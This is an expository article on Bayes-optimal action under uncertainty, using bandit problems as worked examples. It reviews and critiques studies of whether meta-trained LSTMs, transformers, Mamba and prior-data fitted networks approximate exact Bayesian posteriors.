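# When Learned AI Systems Act Near-Optimally Under Uncertainty

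## What it means to act Bayes-optimally

An agent acts Bayes-optimally when it assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected value under its current probabilities. That expected value includes how much the information gained from the action will improve later choices. The standard grew out of Frank Ramsey's work on belief and choice in the 1920s, Leonard Savage's in the 1950s, and Richard Bellman's development of dynamic programming in the same decade. Some trained neural networks come very close to this standard on certain tasks, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into them, while others deviate from it in systematic ways.

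### Updating a belief

Let θ stand for a hypothesis about the environment, for instance that a certain coin lands heads 70% of the time. Before any evidence the agent gives each hypothesis a probability P(θ); together these form its prior. Once it has seen data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

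The term P(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if θ is true, and the denominator makes the results sum to one. To forecast the next observation x, the agent averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, with their posterior probabilities as weights. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(x \mid D) = \sum_{\theta} P(x \mid \theta, D)\,P(\theta \mid D)$$

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, is unknown and has a uniform prior, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the sums become integrals. Three heads and one tail have likelihood θ³(1 − θ), which integrates to 1/20 between 0 and 1. The posterior density is therefore 20θ³(1 − θ), and the chance of heads on the next toss is its mean, 20 × (1/5 − 1/6) = 4/6. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that after n tosses with h heads, the forecast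 is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The raw frequency here is 3/4, but the uniform prior moves the forecast towards one half, as if the agent had seen one extra head and one extra tail. The order of the tosses doesn't affect the forecast, so the agent needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. This pair of counts is the simplest example of a belief state.

Coin examples make it easy to miss how much a prediction depends on the prior. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this dependence with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone continues it with 5, but the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also passes through all four numbers, and its next value is 29. Both hypotheses give the data probability one, so the update doesn't change the odds between them, and any preference for 5 must come from the prior.

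### Choosing, and paying to learn

For a single decision with nothing to follow, the rule for action is short. If U(a, θ) is the value of action a when θ is true, the Bayes-optimal action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid D)\,U(a, \theta)$$

When more decisions follow, an action also changes what the agent will believe when it makes them. Write b for the current belief state, r for the immediate reward and b′ for the belief state after the outcome. The best achievable value then satisfies Bellman's equation,

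$$V(b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + V(b') \mid b, a\,\right]$$

which one solves backwards from the last decision, after which nothing more is to be had.

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two slot machines, repeated a fixed number of times. It is the smallest problem in which this second term changes the answer. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the version with one known arm to a 1956 paper by Bellman. Suppose the known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55, the other arm pays 1 with an unknown probability under a uniform prior, and there are two pulls.

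Pulling the known arm twice yields 1.100 on average. The unknown arm has a mean of only 0.5, so trying it first lowers the expected reward from the first pull by 0.05. But the result helps the agent choose the second pull. With probability one half, the first pull succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent stays with the unknown arm. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the known arm. The second pull therefore has an expected reward of ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.608, which brings the total for both pulls to 1.108. Trying the unknown arm first is slightly better here, but pulling the known arm twice would be better if its success probability were above 5/9.

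The second pull had an expected reward of 0.55 for an agent that had learned nothing and 0.608 for one that had seen a single outcome. Decision theorists call the difference, about 0.058, the expected value of sample information. Here it exceeds the 0.05 of expected reward that the agent gives up to take the sample. The agent that explores is still maximising expected reward, and it values exploration only for the later choices it improves. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general form of this construction for environments that change as the agent acts. It is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its "state" combines the condition of the environment with the agent's belief about it. A policy that is optimal for this combined state is Bayes-optimal for the original problem.

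### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Before the first pull, both arms are close to a coin flip. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, comes to 0.99 bits for the known arm and 1 bit for the unknown one. Yet only the unknown arm is worth investigating. For the known arm, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric: the agent knows everything there is to know about the machine and still cannot say whether the next pull will pay. For the unknown arm, part of it is epistemic, since the agent does not know which machine it faces. The standard way to separate the two is

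$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(Y \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(\theta; Y)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where Y is the next outcome, H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing θ would reduce the entropy of Y on average. Under the uniform prior the split is 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. One pull brings the epistemic part down to 0.20 and leaves the expected aleatoric part at 0.72.

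The 0.28 bits are an average under the prior, so the agent's actual reduction in entropy can be quite different. If the true probability is 0.5, a thousand pulls will leave the forecast near 50/50 and the entropy near one bit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats the mutual-information term as an estimate of how far uncertainty will eventually fall, and finds that the estimate can be very inaccurate on small datasets, even in toy problems with exact inference. The paper proposes dropping the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and instead estimating how much a given way of gathering data will lower the expected loss in a given decision.

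Whether more evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which evidence it is. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and the formula above can contradict each other. In Young's construction, a hidden bit fixes the label at one location, while all the training data come from another location where labels are fair coin flips. Under the formula, the uncertainty about the first location is entirely epistemic. More training data would not reduce it, but a single observation at the first location would remove it. Similarly, an agent in the bandit problem could pull the known arm a million times and learn nothing about the other one. So "more evidence could reduce it" has to mean evidence that some available action would produce, and an agent can remain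 uncertain because of its own choices.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the hypotheses. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people ordinarily treat as pure chance, though someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise counts uncertainty as aleatoric if it is irreducible under the chosen model, and notes that a richer model may reveal structure in the same noise. The boundary is clear for the bandit because the hypotheses are fixed in advance. They differ only in θ, the arm's payoff probability, and any uncertainty that would remain if θ were known is treated as chance.

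### Optimality gap and regret

Even a Bayes-optimal agent does worse on average than an agent that knows the true environment. An agent that knew the unknown arm's payoff probability would pull the better arm both times and collect 1.3025 on average over the prior. An agent's shortfall can therefore be measured in two ways. The optimality gap is its shortfall against the Bayes-optimal agent with the same information, and regret is its shortfall against the agent that knows the true environment.

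| Strategy | Expected reward | Optimality gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown arm first, then the better-looking arm | 1.1083 | 0 | 0.1942 |
| Known arm twice | 1.1000 | 0.0083 | 0.2025 |
| Unknown arm twice | 1.0000 | 0.1083 | 0.3025 |

Most of the regret in the table comes from the agent's initial ignorance, and no strategy could have avoided it. Over long horizons, this unavoidable regret can become small relative to the total reward. With two unknown arms, uniform priors and 3,000 trials, an agent that knew each arm's success probability would expect about 2,000 successes, and Jacko computed that the Bayes-optimal strategy falls only about 5 short. In pure forecasting, if the true hypothesis θ* has prior probability P(θ*), the Bayesian forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster that knows θ* by at most log 1/P(θ*), however long the sequence. For a prior of one in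 a thousand, this bound is about 10 bits.

*Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ignoring evidence substantially reduces an agent's average reward. The agent sees three numbers one at a time and may keep one. In the common world, each number is usually 0 and occasionally 1/ε, where ε is small. In a rare world, which has prior probability ε², each number is usually 1/ε and occasionally 1/ε³. If the first number is 0, the agent must be in the common world and should take 1/ε whenever it appears. If the first number is 1/ε, the agent has reason to hold out for 1/ε³. As ε shrinks, the average reward approaches 5 for the Bayes-optimal policy, 4 for the best policy that ignores earlier observations, and 6 for an agent that knows the world from the start. Ignoring earlier observations therefore leads to a regret of 2, but only 1 of that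 is avoidable, because the Bayes-optimal policy also has a regret of 1.

AmaniHamedani and colleagues also compare agents with a "prophet" who sees the whole sequence in advance. This is a harsher comparison than regret because the prophet knows even the chance outcomes. When all the numbers within a world come from the same distribution and there are many possible worlds, no algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/e (about 37%) of the prophet's reward. Algorithms can still come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal policy, so an agent may score low against a prophet even when it acts almost optimally.

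### Relative to a prior and an objective

Suppose that the agent in the two-pull problem had already watched the unknown arm pay on 49 of 98 pulls. Its estimate would still be 0.5, but one more success would raise it only to 51/101, about 0.505, which is below the known arm's 0.55. No result from the first pull could change the second choice, so exploring would only lower the expected total from 1.10 to 1.05. Exploring is therefore optimal under the original prior but a mistake under this one, even though the first pull has the same expected payoff in both cases.

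The objective matters as much. With a single pull left, the unknown arm is worth trying only if the known arm gives a reward with probability below 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.556 with two pulls left and 0.591 with three. Discounting later rewards lowers it. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes in general terms that an agent that cares little about later rewards has little reason to explore. In the two-pull problem, the second reward must count for at least 6/7 as much as the first for exploring to be worthwhile. An observer therefore cannot call an agent irrational for declining to explore without knowing what it believes and how far ahead it is planning.

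A Bayes-optimal strategy does best on average over the prior, but another strategy can do better in a particular environment. If the unknown arm's true probability is 0.2, the optimal strategy earns an average of 0.68 over the two pulls, while an agent that never tries that arm earns 1.10. If the true probability is 0.9, the optimal strategy earns 1.765, compared with 1.10. Jacko found the same thing on a larger scale. When the two arms pay with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, a heuristic called the knowledge gradient, which treats each decision as the last chance to learn, has lower average regret than the strategy that is Bayes-optimal for uniform priors. The Bayes-optimal strategy did best for the three other pairs of probabilities he tried. Bickford Smith and colleagues call Bayes-optimality subjective because it concerns the fit between beliefs, preferences and action, so a system can be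 Bayes-optimal while its beliefs are badly wrong, for instance because the true environment is not among its hypotheses.

### Yardsticks

Researchers can measure how close a system comes to Bayes-optimal behavior in four main ways. The KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive p to the system's forecast q is the sum over outcomes of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], and it equals the expected extra log loss from using q instead of p. Lost reward is the optimality gap measured in the task's own reward. Calibration is the match between forecasts and frequencies, so events that the system gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Coherence tests check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, reordering coin tosses should not change the forecast, and today's forecast should equal the average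 of tomorrow's possible forecasts (for the unknown arm, ½ = ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3). Coherence and calibration averaged over the prior are necessary for Bayes-optimality but not sufficient. For example, a forecaster who meets many coins with uniformly distributed biases and always states the base rate, one half, is perfectly calibrated because half of all tosses land heads, but learns nothing about any individual coin.

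This forecaster also passes the coherence tests, because it is exactly Bayes-optimal for someone certain that every coin is fair. Its error shows up in its KL divergence from the right answer, which rises towards 0.28 bits per toss as the tosses of each coin accumulate. That is the amount of epistemic uncertainty it failed to resolve. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Young points to an even stronger reason for caution, a 1998 proof that a forecaster can achieve calibration against a sequence chosen by an adversary.

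KL divergence and lost reward are stricter, but the first measures only forecasts and the second only choices. Zero divergence after every possible history establishes that a system forecasts optimally, but the system may still choose badly by pulling the known arm twice. A system can also lose no reward while misjudging the odds. For example, after a success, an agent that estimates the unknown arm's chance of success at 0.60 instead of the correct 0.667 will still make the right choice.

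### Why exact optimality is usually out of reach

The two-pull problem took a few lines of arithmetic because it has so few belief states. According to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a bandit with n arms that either pay or do not has on the order of h²ⁿ belief states over a horizon of h pulls. With two unknown arms and 100 pulls, there are about 4.6 million combinations of successes and failures, and with ten arms there are about 3 × 10²².

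One exception is a bandit problem with an infinite horizon, independent arms and geometrically discounted rewards, where the agent can give each arm a separate score, the Gittins index, and pull the arm with the highest one. This method doesn't work in contextual bandits, where the payoffs depend on features that the agent sees before each choice. Murphy reports that solving these problems exactly is provably intractable. For environments with changing states, *Better Optimism By Bayes* calls the exact solution intractable even when there are only a handful of states, because the beliefs are continuous or unbounded in number and every step requires an integral over the whole posterior. Even forecasting alone can be too hard because, as Ortega and colleagues note, the sum over hypotheses generally has no workable closed form outside special families of distributions.

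Jacko lists the intractability of the two-armed problem among the field's myths. Papers up to 2018 mostly stopped at around 100 or 200 trials, but his program found the optimal first action for up to 4,440 trials on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Problems of this size are useful test beds because they are large enough to be interesting but still have a known answer.

"Near-optimal" is vague unless we say how far a system is from the optimum. Theorems bound the regret of a popular family of bandit algorithms, which add a bonus to the estimate of any arm that the agent has seldom tried. Jacko compared these algorithms with the computed optimum and found that two standard versions had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal strategy. A version he tuned by hand still had about twice the optimal regret. The theorems are correct, but their bounds allow large constants. AmaniHamedani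 and colleagues directly prove closeness to the Bayes-optimal policy for optimal stopping, but their proof covers an algorithm that they designed for the purpose. A trained network ordinarily comes with no such proof, so the evidence has to be a measured gap on a task whose optimum someone can compute.

Simulation is a poor substitute for exact calculation when the differences between strategies are small. In the two-pull problem, one would have to play both the best strategy and the strategy of pulling the known arm twice about 60,000 times each to separate them by two standard errors, while the exact calculation can be done by hand. A gap measured at one scale also need not hold at another. Some strategies in Jacko's comparison performed in fundamentally different ways on short trials and on trials of a thousand or more.

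## How training on many tasks produces Bayesian prediction

A network's forecasts can follow Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it. Under the right conditions, training the network on sequences from many tasks and penalising it for giving a low probability to what happens next is enough. Ortega and colleagues give a general argument for this, using only the basic rules of probability and one fact about KL divergence.

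### From log loss to the posterior predictive

In each round of training the designer draws a task θ from a distribution P(θ), for instance a coin with a random bias. The designer then generates a sequence x from that task and shows it to the network one symbol at a time. Before each symbol the network outputs a probability for every possible next symbol. Its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came, summed over the sequence. If q(x) is the product of those probabilities, the expected loss is

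$$L(q) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{x} P(x \mid \theta)\,\left[-\log q(x)\right]$$

The network never sees θ, so q(x) is the same whichever task produced the sequence. We can therefore do the sum over tasks first, which merges all the distributions P(x | θ) into a single mixture, P(x) = Σ P(θ)P(x | θ). The loss becomes

$$L(q) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy H(P) doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals P. A network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only when its sequence probabilities equal those of the mixture.

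A mixture sounds like a fixed average over tasks, but its forecasts adapt to the data. To get the probability of the next symbol, divide the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} \frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t} \mid \theta)}{P(x_{<t})}\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, so the whole expression is the posterior predictive. Its prior is the distribution of tasks the designer trained the system on.

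Suppose a million coins have uniformly distributed biases and each is tossed five times. About 50,000 of the sequences begin with three heads and then a tail, and about 33,300 of those continue with a head. A network's best forecast for these sequences is therefore heads with probability 2/3, which is the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule. Nobody has to calculate a posterior, because coins that favour heads produce this opening more often and so make up a larger share of the sequences that have it. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, and this filtering turns a hard inference problem into an ordinary regression problem.

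Under other losses, the best output is a different summary of the same posterior. For squared error, for example, it is the posterior mean. Ortega and colleagues also note that the mixture's forecasts converge to those of the true task as data accumulate, although the posterior may not converge. If two hypotheses give the same forecasts from some point on, further data cannot distinguish them, but a forecaster doesn't need to distinguish them to predict well.

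### What the derivation assumes

The argument is about the best possible network, and a real one can fall short of it for several reasons. The test tasks must come from the training distribution, which makes the problem realizable. The loss constrains forecasts only after histories that can occur in training, and it weights each history by how often it occurs. If a history occurs once in a million sequences, a large error there adds almost nothing to the loss.

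The network also needs enough memory to store the summary of the past that the optimal forecast requires (for a coin, the numbers of heads and tails) and enough capacity to compute the forecast from that summary.

Finally, training has to reach the minimum of the expected loss. In practice, gradient descent lowers the average loss over a finite sample of sequences, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. With too few tasks, the network may learn from a different distribution than its designer intended. The derivation doesn't show whether an actual network meets these conditions, so researchers have to test the network on tasks with a known answer.

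### The first direct test

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses 14 tasks whose optimal solutions can be computed. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation from a source whose parameter stays fixed for the episode. Three of these are coin tasks with different priors over the bias, three use a three-sided die, two have exponentially distributed observations and two have Gaussian ones. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payoffs and two with Gaussian payoffs. Every episode lasts 20 steps and begins with a fresh draw of the hidden parameter.

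The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. The forecasting networks had a memory of 64 numbers and learned from log loss. The bandit networks had 512 numbers and learned by reinforcement learning to maximise discounted reward. For bandits, the policy with the highest average reward over the prior is Bayes-optimal by definition, so the open question was whether training would find it. (Agents that act raise further problems, because they influence which data they see.)

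For forecasts, Mikulik and colleagues summed the KL divergence from the optimal forecast to the network's over the 20 steps of each episode, then averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For bandits, they compared average rewards, since several policies can be optimal. With ten training runs per task, they found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents on both kinds of task. Separate runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. The networks mastered different parts of the episode at different times during training.

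The bandit evidence is somewhat weaker than the forecasting evidence. The reference agent chose arms by their Gittins indices, which are calculated for an infinite horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, about 36% of the total discounted weight lies beyond step 20, so the reference agent may fall a little short of the best policy for 20 steps. The measure is the absolute difference between two average rewards, so a network could make different mistakes from the reference agent and still score close to zero. The result shows that the networks earned about as much as a very good Bayesian strategy, but not that they pulled the same arms.

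Mikulik and colleagues also trained feedforward networks, which have no memory, on a fixed window of recent observations. Networks with short windows performed much worse. A window as long as the episode almost restored performance on the die tasks and on tasks with precise Gaussian observations, but on other tasks performance levelled off below the LSTM's. So a network can receive all the relevant data and still fail to learn the right function of them. Layers three units wide would in principle have been enough for the forecasting tasks, but the smallest networks also took longer to train and converged less smoothly.

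### Comparing the memories

Two systems can give the same answers by different means, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents stored in memory. Their test adapts simulation, an idea from computer science. The test treats each agent as a machine whose memory state changes with every observation and determines its next output. Machine A simulates machine B if a consistent rule translates each state of B into a state of A that produces the same output, and the states still correspond after both machines receive the same observation.

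In a coin task, the optimal agent's state is a pair of counts. To test whether this agent simulates the network, the researchers first reduced the LSTM's memory to between two and four principal components to make the comparison manageable. These components captured 88% to 97% of the memory's variation after training. The researchers then trained a small auxiliary network to translate the reduced memory into counts, and checked whether the forecast from those counts matched the LSTM's own.

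Translating the LSTM's memory into the optimal agent's state worked very well on all 14 tasks. The reverse translation often gave noticeably wrong outputs, which Mikulik and colleagues attribute to extra information in the LSTM's memory. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because the counts are equal. The LSTM may be in a different state after each sequence, and no function can map one pair of counts to both states. Log loss doesn't penalize the network for keeping the order of the tosses, as long as its forecasts are right.

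The method may also have contributed to the mismatch. To place an optimal state into the LSTM, the researchers used the translation to set its leading components and set the rest to their averages, which discards whatever those other components normally contribute. Either way, the asymmetry is compatible with optimal forecasting, because the network's memory contains the Bayesian summary along with other information.

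Being able to decode a posterior from a network's memory is weak evidence that the network uses it. In a control on the bandit tasks, the researchers could often translate the memory of an *untrained* LSTM into the optimal agent's state about as accurately as that of a trained one. A large random recurrent network tends to give each history a different memory state, so the counts can be recovered even though the network has learned nothing. The network's outputs must also match the optimal agent's, and before training they did not.

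### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) ran this kind of comparison on newer architectures, mainly the transformer, which current language models use. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each position read directly from any earlier one. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the exact posterior is available at every step and there are far too many possible tasks for a network to memorise. This posterior is over the hidden features of the task, not the network's own weights.

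In the bijection task, a random one-to-one mapping sends 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees some input–output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. Since no output occurs twice, the Bayesian prediction is uniform over the outputs that have not appeared. Its entropy starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 1 bit when two candidates remain. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so almost every test mapping is new. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. For new inputs, its KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive was 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

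The other main task used a hidden Markov model, a system with an unseen state that changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. The model had five states and five symbols, and its transition and emission probabilities differed for each sequence. A header at the start of the sequence gave the network these probabilities, so it had to infer only the current state. The forward algorithm computes the exact probability of each state. At each step, it uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then updates that prediction using the new symbol.

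A simpler system might have two states, A and B, and stay in its current state 80% of the time. If the belief in A is 0.90, it should fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 one step later, before any new evidence. If the next symbol is twice as likely under A as under B, the belief rises to about 0.85. On the five-state version, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average entropy error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits and a KL divergence of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats. Randomly relabelling the hidden states barely changed its error, so it wasn't relying on particular labels.

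The transformer did less well with a continuous unknown. On a linear regression task with three random weights and six example points, its predictions diverged from the exact forecast by 0.034 nats, about 40 times as much as on bijections. A feedforward network of the same size diverged by 0.22 nats.

### Three jobs of a belief state

Agarwal and colleagues divide the work of a belief state into three parts. *Accumulation* is adding up evidence about something fixed, such as a coin's bias or the set of outputs already used. *Transport* is revising the belief because the world may have changed, as when 0.90 fell to 0.74 above. *Binding* is storing separate facts so that a later cue can retrieve the right one.

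They tested binding with associative recall. The network reads 16 pairs of symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair and must produce the second. Any pair could be tested, so the network has to store all of them. Little of this is Bayesian in the ordinary sense, because nothing is uncertain once the network has found the right pair, but many inference problems require such lookups as intermediate steps.

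The four architectures in the comparison were the transformer, the LSTM, a plain feedforward network and Mamba, a recurrent network whose rule for updating its memory depends on the current input. The first two columns of numbers show average entropy errors in bits.

| Network | Bijection (accumulation) | Hidden Markov model (transport) | Recall accuracy (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
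| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The LSTM does as well as the others at accumulation, no better than a feedforward network at transport, and no better than chance at recall. This is consistent with the success of LSTMs in the 2020 experiments, where the parameters of all 14 tasks stayed fixed throughout each episode. The networks never had to transport a belief, so they only needed to keep a few running totals.

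Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. On the hidden Markov task, Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A linear readout from that layer explained 40% of the variation in the exact posterior's entropy, compared with 0.4% for the same readout from the LSTM. In the bijection transformer, attention narrowed from layer to layer onto the candidates that were still possible. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as hypothesis elimination, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational.

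I would be more cautious about the explanation than about the pattern.

 

The hidden Markov task tests more than transport, because the network must also look up the transition probabilities in the header at every step, which resembles binding. The LSTM may have failed at transport or at the lookup. Agarwal and colleagues say that the table shows what each architecture achieved under standard training rather than the best it could achieve.

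Mamba's twofold lead over the transformer on this task also means little, because tuning can change the error by much more than that. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits of another transformer, although both had about 2.7 million parameters. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they had optimised the better one for the task.

### How exact, and how new

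Agarwal and colleagues claim "the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realize exact Bayesian posteriors". The errors are very small, but "exact" overstates the result. They describe the 0.003-bit error on bijections as smaller than single-precision rounding noise, but single precision can represent an entropy of 4 bits to within a millionth of a bit.

The reported divergences are also hard to reconcile with the total variation distances in the same table. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. For the hidden Markov task, the table gives an average KL divergence of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats and an average distance of 0.018, but Pinsker's inequality allows an average distance of at most 0.007 at that divergence. If the distances are right, the divergence must be at least 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats for this task and at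 least 1.5 × 10⁻³ nats for bijections. These values would still be close to optimal, but they are two to six times the published ones.

Agarwal and colleagues' claim to be first doesn't hold up well either. They argue that earlier work could not tell Bayesian computation from memorised templates because natural language has no known posterior. But five years earlier, Mikulik and colleagues had used tasks with closed-form posteriors and drawn new parameters from a continuous prior in every episode, which also rules out memorising the tasks. The wind-tunnel paper cites neither that study nor Ortega and colleagues' 2019 derivation. Its contribution is to extend the work to transformers and Mamba, to hidden states that change, and to tasks on which some architectures fail.

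### Where the error remains in larger networks

In 2021, before the wind tunnels, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers that learn from millions of synthetic datasets to predict the missing labels in a new one. They compared some of these networks with exact Bayesian forecasts. The approach is a form of amortized inference, in which the network is trained once and then handles each new dataset in a single pass. It has since become a leading method for tabular data.

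In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) say there is only thin evidence on how closely these networks follow the posterior predictive distribution. They divide a network's excess log loss, relative to an oracle that knows the true task, into three parts.

- *Prior error* arises because real datasets differ from the synthetic ones.
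- *Context error* is what even an exact Bayesian loses from having seen only a finite number of examples.
- *Amortization error* is the network's average KL divergence from the posterior predictive of its own training prior.

When the test datasets come from the training prior, the first part is zero. The optimality gap in log loss is then the amortization error, and the regret is the sum of context error and amortization error. Training can reduce only the amortization error, because context error is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and remains however good the network is.

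Measuring that error requires the true posterior predictive, which nobody can compute for the elaborate priors used in current products. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a more tractable prior. A small random neural network generated the labels, and the features came from either a Gaussian distribution or the generator used for TabICL, a leading model. Their reference was Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior, with 24 separate chains per dataset. The trained networks came very close to this reference for contexts of 4 to 4,096 examples, although the reference was slightly better at classification.

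The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs near the boundary between the two classes. With 64 examples, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total divergence, and with 1,024 or more they accounted for over 80%. With 4,096 examples, the network's forecast fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. Yet the network was well calibrated on average, so a calibration test would have missed these errors. The reference is also least reliable near the boundary, but overall the network's error was several times larger than the reference's.

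Full-scale priors have no reference answer, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks separately and compared them with each other. The networks' average amortization error equals the error of their averaged forecast plus the gain from averaging. This gain is measurable without knowing the right answer, and on data from the training prior, the average error is at least that large. The method cannot detect errors that all the networks share.

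More training data reduced one source of error roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets, as theory predicts. Disagreement between networks fell quickly until about 10,000 datasets, then flattened. Between that point and the largest training sets, the share of real-world test cases on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. Some of the disagreement on real data arises because the datasets are unfamiliar, but synthetic test data showed the same pattern.

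Even at the full size of 27.5 million parameters, an average of eight networks beat its typical member on all 51 benchmark datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the cases where errors persist are rare under the training prior. That would follow from the derivation, because log loss weights each case by its frequency and training therefore does little to correct errors on rare ones. Averaging separately trained networks helps with these cases because the networks' errors partly cancel.

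### Sequences longer than those in training

The derivation constrains a network only up to the length of its training sequences. Beyond that, its behavior depends on how it computes its forecasts. A recurrent network that has learned the correct update can in principle keep applying it. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues ran LSTMs trained on 20 steps for 30 steps, and the networks continued to track the optimum.

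The wind-tunnel transformer held up less well. On hidden Markov sequences, its average error rose from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits at the training length of 20 to 0.0125 at length 30 and 0.0288 at length 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth in error, with no jump just past the training length, as strong evidence that the network learned a general recursive algorithm. The error at length 50 is still small, but it is nearly 400 times the error at length 20, so the network learned at best an approximation of such an algorithm.

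Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant of the same transformer with attention switched off in the top two layers. At the training length of 20, its error was 0.0016 bits, which most observers would call near-optimal. The error rose to 0.56 bits at length 30 and 1.79 bits at length 50, where the maximum possible entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits. A close match to the Bayesian forecast at the training length is therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave on longer sequences.

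*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of what some transformers compute in this situation. It studies empirical Bayes problems, in which one estimates many related quantities at once. Suppose we want to estimate the personal accident rate of each of n drivers from one year of accident counts. The distribution of rates in the population is unknown, but the counts together carry information about it, which improves the estimate for every driver.

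A transformer for this problem is trained on simulated drivers and accidents from randomly generated populations, each with a small number of distinct rates, and is penalised for squared error. Ideally, it would learn to output the posterior mean. Cannella and colleagues prove that, for every population with rates below a fixed limit, the regret of this ideal estimator is at most a constant times log³n / (n (log log n)²), which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. The bound holds even if the real population has a continuous spread of rates, which the simulations never produce.

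The proof relaxes the condition that test tasks must come from the training distribution. The prior only has to put enough probability on populations that produce nearly the same data as the real one, and the posterior then concentrates on those populations as the number of drivers grows. However, the theorem is about the ideal estimator. Cannella and colleagues prove that this estimator can be learned from simulated datasets, but the number they show to be sufficient grows faster than any power of n.

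Their account of longer inputs starts from the architecture. A transformer without position information or masking treats its input as an unordered collection. In their model, its estimate for one driver depends only on that driver's count and on the *proportions* of the different counts in the whole input. Doubling the input by repeating every count leaves each estimate unchanged. A network trained on n observations thus handles a longer input of length m as if it were n observations with the same proportions. The effect is to raise the likelihood to a power below one:

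$$P_{\alpha}(G \mid X) \propto P(G)\,P(X \mid G)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{m}$$

where G is the population and X the observed counts. Statisticians call the result a fractional posterior.

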